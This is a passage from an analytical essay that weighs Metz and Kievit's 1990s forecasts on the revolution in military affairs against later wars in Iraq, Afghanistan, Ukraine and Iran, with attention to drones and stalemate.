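Against a peer competitor, the United States might be unable to move ships and troops within reach, and would then have to cause damage or disruption from a distance. Some optimists expected advanced countries to fight by crashing each other's computers. Metz and Kievit raised the possibility, without predicting it, that such a war could instead become a bloody stalemate like the First World War. If weapons were accurate enough, any electronic signal would draw an attack, and "To turn on equipment would be to die." Civilians might not be safe either, because a country with very advanced weapons could still hate its enemy enough to use them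 for annihilation.

They also worried about how a war with a peer might start. A foreign government might see the United States, the only superpower, radically improving its forces when nobody threatened it, and suspect that it meant to impose its will. That government would then improve its own forces, which American planners, knowing their own intentions were good, would take as a sign of aggression. Both sides would end up less secure, in an arms race over quality instead of numbers. The United States could reassure potential allies by sharing the technology, but this would spread knowledge that a future challenger could use.

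### Three options and no choice

Metz and Kievit ended with three options for the United States. It could continue towards precision strike and information warfare, mainly for use against regional powers with conventional armies. It could also stop and consolidate its advantage, or push the revolution in a different direction.

Metz and Kievit did not decide whether the United States should pursue the revolution. They wanted leaders to decide first what the armed forces were for, since spreading democracy would require troops for long occupations, while withdrawing from foreign quarrels would require only defence and short deterrent strikes. Meanwhile, they proposed an organisation to study the revolution, much as the RAND Corporation had studied nuclear strategy in the 1950s. It should be independent, they said, because an armour officer cannot easily argue for an army without tanks if he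 will soon return to a tank unit.

It was reasonable for Metz and Kievit not to name the next enemy in 1995, and more honest to give advice that varied with the enemy than to guess confidently. But "a different direction" could mean robots against a peer competitor or Special Forces against militias, which are almost opposite programmes. They had also stressed how long it takes to build a new kind of force, so waiting for the enemy to become clear risks having the new force too late. They wanted leaders to be able to recognise when the time for radical change had come, but said little about what evidence should persuade them, which is a more serious weakness than their refusal to choose.

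### Swarms and killing robots

Many analysts expected a second stage in which "brilliant" weapons would make sophisticated decisions about when and how to act, and thousands of tiny machines would gather intelligence. Metz and Kievit thought the United States should move towards such technologies if it had to prepare for war with a peer competitor, because tanks and manned aircraft probably would not decide such a war.

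The ideas about swarms came from Martin Libicki, whose *The Small and the Many* (1994) described three forms of future war. In pop-up warfare, which 1990s technology would produce between opponents with comparable capabilities, both sides hide most of the time and appear only briefly to move or shoot. In the mesh, the United States uses a network of sensors to find an enemy that has modern industry but poor information systems, but the sensors are expensive and eventually become targets themselves. In fire-ant warfare, they are replaced by networks of cheap sensors and weapons, which can survive heavy losses because no single part matters much.

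Metz built on this in *The Next Twist of the RMA*, crediting Libicki. He contrasted Libicki's preference for "the small and the many" over "the large, the complex, and the few" with the Pentagon's habit of buying fewer, better and more expensive systems. He thought official plans used new technology to fight the old kind of war better. Metz's *Armed Conflict in the 21st Century* (2000), published some months earlier, had also suggested that official thinking might be too narrow.

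Metz expected military robots to begin with dangerous or tedious work such as clearing mines. Robots able to fight would take longer, especially on land, where conditions are hardest for autonomous machines. He found the idea of a machine killing without direct human control frightening, and expected bitter argument over how much freedom a robot should have to attack a target, and whether programming it in advance would be enough or a person should have to approve each shot. He also asked whether the United States could still fight beside allies who had no robots and would therefore suffer far more casualties. Since private companies would do most of the development, he asked whether anyone could control the spread of robots.

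Metz left all these questions open. He was firmer about psychotechnology. In 1994 he and Kievit had wanted research into it, but he now thought the United States should avoid it unless world security changed fundamentally.

The article makes two very different predictions about future war. Metz wrote that twenty-first-century wars were likely to be decided in days, hours or even minutes. But he also warned that if large states fought each other in the first decade or so of the century, neither side might be able to advance. "The generals of 2020 may be like those of 1915", he wrote, meaning that they would understand rapid manoeuvre but lack the technology or doctrine to achieve it. The two predictions are compatible if the stalemate comes first. Metz expected technology to break it eventually, perhaps by letting scattered forces swarm briefly onto a target and then disperse.

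Metz thought the main cause of the stalemate would be the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which would make it too dangerous to concentrate troops and hard to keep an offensive supplied. In 1995 he and Kievit had expected precision weapons and electronic detection to cause it.

### Gray's test

By 2006 the Pentagon had adopted the revolution as official policy under the name "transformation". Gray reviewed twelve years of debate and concluded that the idea of a revolution in military affairs was useful if people did not take it too seriously. He agreed with several of Metz and Kievit's 1995 hypotheses. He wrote that every revolutionary change in warfare sets off a search for antidotes, which may be political as well as military, and that the antidotes eventually succeed. He called it a fantasy that the United States could indefinitely discourage rivals from competing.

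Gray also warned against a way of war that works well only in a narrow range of cases. This is the band-width problem, though he didn't use the term. Metz and Kievit wanted planners to rank the likely enemies and build a force accordingly, but Gray wanted a force flexible enough to fight all of them. His model was the army of Alexander the Great, which beat regular and irregular enemies in every kind of terrain. But Gray admits that Alexander's success depended mainly on his own genius and his soldiers' loyalty, which a defence department can't produce on demand.

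Gray's main objection was that analysts had studied warfare and neglected its context. He listed six contexts of war: political, strategic, social and cultural, economic, technological and geographical. He considered politics the most important because it gives the fighting its purpose. Metz and Kievit had similarly insisted that strategy should guide technology, so Gray's objection applies more to the enthusiasts than to them.

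Gray is more critical of the idea that anyone can recognise a revolution while it is happening. Krepinevich's definition requires a dramatic rise in effectiveness, which only battle can demonstrate, and even a victory may prove little if the enemy was weak. Metz and Kievit's critical mass is also hard to recognise at the time. After 1940 it was easy to see when Germany had reached it, but a planner in 1935 would have had trouble telling it from another false start.

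Gray uses a distinction that the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray drew in 2001 between revolutions in military affairs, which states pursue on purpose, and military revolutions, which transform politics and society and which nobody controls. This is close to the division between minor and major revolutions. Murray later described the change driven by science, information technology and communications as a military revolution, still in progress and with no clear end. Gray likewise thought the American transformation was best understood as a response to such a revolution. On that view, the United States could not decline the revolution and could argue only about the details.

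The details still included most of what worried Metz and Kievit, such as which enemies to prepare for. Gray cites Knox and Murray's finding that successful innovators worked on specific problems and planned to fight actual enemies. In 1995 the United States had no such enemy to plan against.

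## Which of their forecasts came true?

Judged by what they said they expected, Metz and Kievit did best on how weak enemies would fight and worst on the political future of the Third World. This assessment excludes their imaginary history of 2010, which they offered only as a possibility, and the hopes of other analysts, which they were only reporting. It gives more weight to forecasts that use "will" or "likely" than to those that use "may".

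### Iraq and Afghanistan

In 1995 Metz and Kievit wrote that the "perfect" opponent for the new American force was a mid-level army with rigid leadership and easily detected tanks. They thought a band-width problem was likely if the United States met a different kind of enemy early in the next century. In Iraq, the United States fought an army that fit their description and, straight afterwards, a different kind of enemy.

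American troops took Baghdad in three weeks in the spring of 2003. *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Krepinevich 2003) reports that guided weapons made up 7 percent of the bombs in the 1991 air campaign and about 70 percent in 2003. In 1991 planners needed several days to prepare each list of targets, and had to fly it out to the Navy's carriers because the services' communications systems did not work together. By 2003 American forces could attack a target within hours of finding it, and sometimes within minutes. But Krepinevich noted that the Iraqis fought with old tanks and no air support, and might have lost to the German army of 1940.

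About 140 American troops died in Iraq before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003. More than 4,000 died there afterwards, and roadside bombs killed more of them than any other weapon. Metz had gone to Iraq that spring with an Army War College team to study the "post-conflict" period, which a senior general had added to the project as an afterthought. In a note on his book *Iraq and the Evolution of American Strategy*, Metz (2008) recalled that this period had more conflict than the conventional war.

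The 1994 warning that enemies would target America's weaker allies also held up well. In June 2014, Iraqi troops whom the United States had trained and equipped fled Mosul when a much smaller force of Islamic State fighters attacked. In August 2021, after twenty years of American support, the Afghan government collapsed as the Taliban reached Kabul.

Metz and Kievit predicted that some enemies would give up electronic communication. Osama bin Laden did this, relied on couriers and stayed hidden for almost ten years. American intelligence found him by tracing one of the couriers, and special forces killed him in a raid in 2011. Raids were the one kind of operation in which Metz and Kievit had expected the new technology to make a large difference.

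They had also said that defeat or disaster might finally make the Pentagon spend seriously on small wars. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, gives an example in his Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). The Pentagon took years to invest properly in armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Once Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half.

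### Was the revolution ever meant for occupations?

The political scientist Keith Shimko argues in *The Iraq Wars and America's Military Revolution* (2010) that the trouble in Iraq does not count against the RMA. According to Michael Weaver's review, Shimko thinks the revolution changed conventional warfare, while stabilising a conquered country was "unrelated to the RMA". This is a good defence of the claim that a revolution took place, but it does not rebut Metz and Kievit, who had said that the revolution would do much less in conflict short of war. Shimko also criticises the Pentagon's version of the idea for treating war as finding targets and destroying them efficiently, which led away from sound counterinsurgency.

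A better objection is that the technology did help in small wars. Krepinevich describes small special forces teams in Afghanistan that located Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters and directed precision strikes against them. Predator drones could watch for long periods and fire their own missiles once someone gave clearance. This partly supports the analysts who said in 1993 that new sensors would help unconventional operations as much as conventional ones. But Krepinevich was writing in the summer of 2003, before the insurgencies had fully developed. He also pointed out that a few American advisers had used air power to similar effect against a North Vietnamese offensive in 1972.

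In *Anticipating Contemporary War* (2011), Antulio Echevarria, who worked at the same Army institute as Metz, asked how well the military thinking of the 1990s had prepared American forces for Iraq and Afghanistan. He concluded that the concepts of the RMA years were irrelevant or of limited use there, because they assumed that speed and precision could replace numbers and that good information could remove most uncertainty. American forces did adapt, but he thought they could have done so while losing far fewer lives and spending far less money. He also regretted that concepts for other kinds of war were never developed because the resources went to the RMA. Metz and Kievit had made the same argument about money in 1995, without figures to support it.

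Metz reached a similar view. In *The Trajectory of Security Transformation*, an essay written after the attacks of September 2001, he said the military had to relearn counterinsurgency or it might find itself "phenomenally skilled at the wrong type of war". In his 2008 book, he blamed strategy for much of what went wrong in Iraq. According to Frank Murphy's review, Metz argued that the Bush administration devoted great resources to creating a democracy but never worked out how this would happen, and underestimated what it would take to stabilise the country.

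The historian Lawrence Freedman was more reluctant to draw general lessons. In *The Counterrevolution in Strategic Affairs* (2011), he agreed that the United States dominated regular war and was caught unprepared by irregular war. But he thought the decade's circumstances were in many ways unique and had led people to exaggerate the strategic value of irregular forces. The wars of the 2020s suggest he was right to be careful, since the largest is between two regular armies. Metz and Kievit correctly predicted what the next decade's enemies would do, but they also suggested that such enemies might dominate the whole century.

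### The attack at home

Metz and Kievit wrote in 1994 that the United States "may no longer provide sanctuary" from foreign conflicts. On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people there. They got some of the details wrong. They said terrorists would use electronic sabotage and enter through cyberspace as well as through airports. The 2001 hijackers came through airports and did not rely on computer attacks, and states and criminals have carried out most of the serious computer attacks since then.

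Their larger mistake was about how the public would respond to attacks. They thought Americans had little tolerance for losses and expected enemies to kill Americans to end public support for involvement abroad. The attacks of 2001 instead created support for invading Afghanistan and made it much easier to win support for invading Iraq. American troops stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years. Elsewhere in the monograph, Metz and Kievit wrote that the deaths of Americans abroad could rally the public behind military action, but they did not apply this to terrorism.

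They had also worried that Americans would give up privacy to fight crime and drugs, and would then readily accept more intrusion to fight foreign enemies. Roughly the reverse happened. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, and the National Security Agency later collected records of most Americans' telephone calls in the name of finding foreign terrorists. The public debate that Metz and Kievit had wanted in advance came only after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Meanwhile most Americans had bought smartphones that could report their owners' location, so it mattered much less whether the government should make travellers carry a locator.

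Metz and Kievit's view of American scruples about drug traffickers has a mixed record. In April 2001 a Peruvian fighter, working with a CIA surveillance crew, shot down a plane carrying American missionaries and killed a woman and her baby. Washington suspended the joint programme. Metz and Kievit had imagined a very similar case, in which the victims' plane carried no drugs. But they had also assumed that a government would want to be able to deny such killings, and when American forces began attacking boats that the government accused of smuggling drugs in September 2025, officials announced the strikes publicly.

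### Faked broadcasts

In 1995 Metz and Kievit proposed that robotics and psychotechnology would drive the next minor revolution. Metz's examples of psychotechnology in 2000 ranged from implants and beams that alter perception to a fake broadcast of an enemy leader surrendering. Hackers tried such a broadcast in March 2022, with a crude fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Zelensky answered with a real video the same day. The fake had little effect, but one crude attempt is weak evidence about what a better fake could do.

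### Drones and the front in Ukraine

Their record on robots is much stronger. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) cites official Ukrainian figures that attribute to drones 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in September 2026, or about 70 percent. Ukrainian units have a reason to claim as many hits as they can, because each one earns them points towards new equipment, but the Defence Ministry says it has every drone hit on video. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put drones' share of all battlefield strikes at 95 percent.

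In 1995 Metz and Kievit wrote that tanks and manned aircraft probably would not decide a war between advanced opponents, and that such a war could become a stalemate like the First World War. In Ukraine, drones can find and kill almost anything within about 20 kilometres of the front, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

The comparison with the First World War has proved almost literal. Russian troops took nearly two years, from February 2024 to January 2026, to advance just under 50 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk. *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts this at about 70 metres a day, slower than the Allied advance on the Somme. The advance then slowed further. At their peak in 2025, Russian forces were taking 450 to 550 square kilometres a month,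 according to figures from the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. In April and May 2026 they had a net loss of about 400 square kilometres, according to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says*. In November they gained less than 20 square kilometres, according to AFP figures in ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026).

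Metz wrote that the generals of 2020 might face the same paralysis as those of 1915, and it came only two years later, in Ukraine. But he expected weapons of mass destruction to cause most of it, whereas in Ukraine cheap drones make it dangerous to concentrate troops. The 1995 monograph was more accurate, since it attributed the paralysis to accurate weapons and electronic detection.

Metz also thought that dispersed forces might eventually break the stalemate by swarming onto a target and scattering again. This has not happened yet. Scharre says that people still pilot most drones remotely or give them only simple automation. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, but he expects true swarms, with thousands of drones reacting together as conditions change, only in the future.

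### Are drones a revolution?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, think war has entered a new era of "precise mass", in which armies can use accurate weapons in huge numbers because they are cheap. This is close to Libicki's "the small and the many", which Metz had taken up in 2000. There is some evidence of the effect in CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, which estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian one in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war, and gives much of the credit to drones.

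Others explain the war with older ideas. *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) introduces two such articles in the autumn 2026 issue of *Parameters*, the Army War College's journal. Tewfik Hamel treats the war as a Russian strategy of attrition, designed to exhaust Ukraine and divide its supporters. Stephan Bolton and John Nagl stress new technology but also find that each year of the war has reinforced old principles about trusting junior commanders. Stephen Biddle, Shimko's main opponent, takes an even stricter view. According to Weaver, he would accept that a revolution had happened only if it had overthrown the modern system of warfare, armies could no longer hide targets under any circumstances, and either firepower or manoeuvre could win a war without the other. The war in Ukraine does not meet this standard, since Russian infantry still get through on foot, though with terrible losses.

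Biddle's standard is so high that few of the military revolutions historians describe would meet it. There is a good case that drones are a revolution by Krepinevich's definition. Ukraine has changed its weapons and tactics and created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. Drones have not produced a decisive result, but Metz and Kievit never said that a revolution must produce one. Like the rifle in their Civil War example, the drone has made battles in Ukraine less decisive because both sides have it.

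### Iran and China

Metz and Kievit predicted that every military breakthrough would provoke a response, and that responses would come faster than in the past. The clearest case of an asymmetric response is the war between the United States and Iran, which lasted 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Scharre reports that American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 early warning plane.

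Iran did not have to win in the air. Its Shahed drones cost about $35,000 each, while the Patriot missiles that shot some of them down cost $4 million each. Scharre estimated that the United States used roughly half of its Patriots. In June the Iranian government was still in power and controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and Scharre judged that the United States had not achieved its objectives. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told Semafor that American planners had not thought through what Iran could do, since they had left important radars without air defences.

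Seven American service members died in the Iran war. Metz and Kievit had expected a force that lost few people to be easier for politicians to use, and perhaps too easy. The war fits both the expectation and the worry. *The Iran War’s Hard Lessons*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a related complaint. It says that the war showcased American precision weapons, but that political leaders need to think harder about how military power will produce the political result they want.

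China has not fought the United States, so the evidence there is only about technology. Scharre says the two countries are essentially even in AI, because Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. He adds that a Chinese company dominates the market for small commercial drones, which military drones developed from. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000.

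Metz and Kievit forecast that rivals would respond faster to military breakthroughs, making the advantage from one "fleeting" in the twenty-first century. This is right for drones and AI, but it was wrong for the revolution they were writing about. The United States showed the world its guided bombs in 1991 and still had a large lead in 2003, whereas Germany's lead in blitzkrieg had lasted only a few years. Guided bombs and stealth aircraft were expensive and hard to build, and the Pentagon kept much of the technology secret. Drones are easier to copy because anyone can buy the parts.

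### What they got wrong

The worst forecast in the 1994 monograph was that "many if not most" Third World states would break into smaller units. Since then only two countries have joined the United Nations after separating from a Third World state, East Timor in 2002 and South Sudan in 2011. Metz and Kievit's fallback forecast was more accurate. They predicted that warlords and militias would hold much of the power in states that survived in name only. This describes Somalia, Libya and Yemen well, although it never became the norm, as they had expected it would.

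They also thought the United States would probably become more selective in the Third World and try to contain conflicts there without addressing their causes. The forecast was reasonable in 1994, just after American troops had left Somalia, and it was accurate for a few years. But after September 2001 the United States tried to rebuild Afghanistan and Iraq at the same time. Metz changed his mind and wrote in *The Trajectory of Security Transformation* that the country needed a strategy to "permanently eradicate the source of aggression".

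Nonlethal weapons have disappointed too, though Metz and Kievit were mostly reporting other people's hopes for them. Police forces in many countries carry electric stun guns, and both sides in Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones, but armies have made little use of the more exotic devices. The American military has a vehicle that heats the skin with a beam of millimetre waves. It sent the vehicle to Afghanistan in 2010, then brought it home without using it. When Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, more than 120 hostages died, most from the gas.

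Metz's own worst forecast came in 2000, when he wrote that twenty-first-century wars were likely to be decided in "days, hours, or even minutes", though he allowed that ending them might take much longer. But the war in Afghanistan lasted twenty years and ended in a Taliban victory. Russia tried to win its war with Ukraine in a few days in February 2022, and both armies were still fighting in December 2026.
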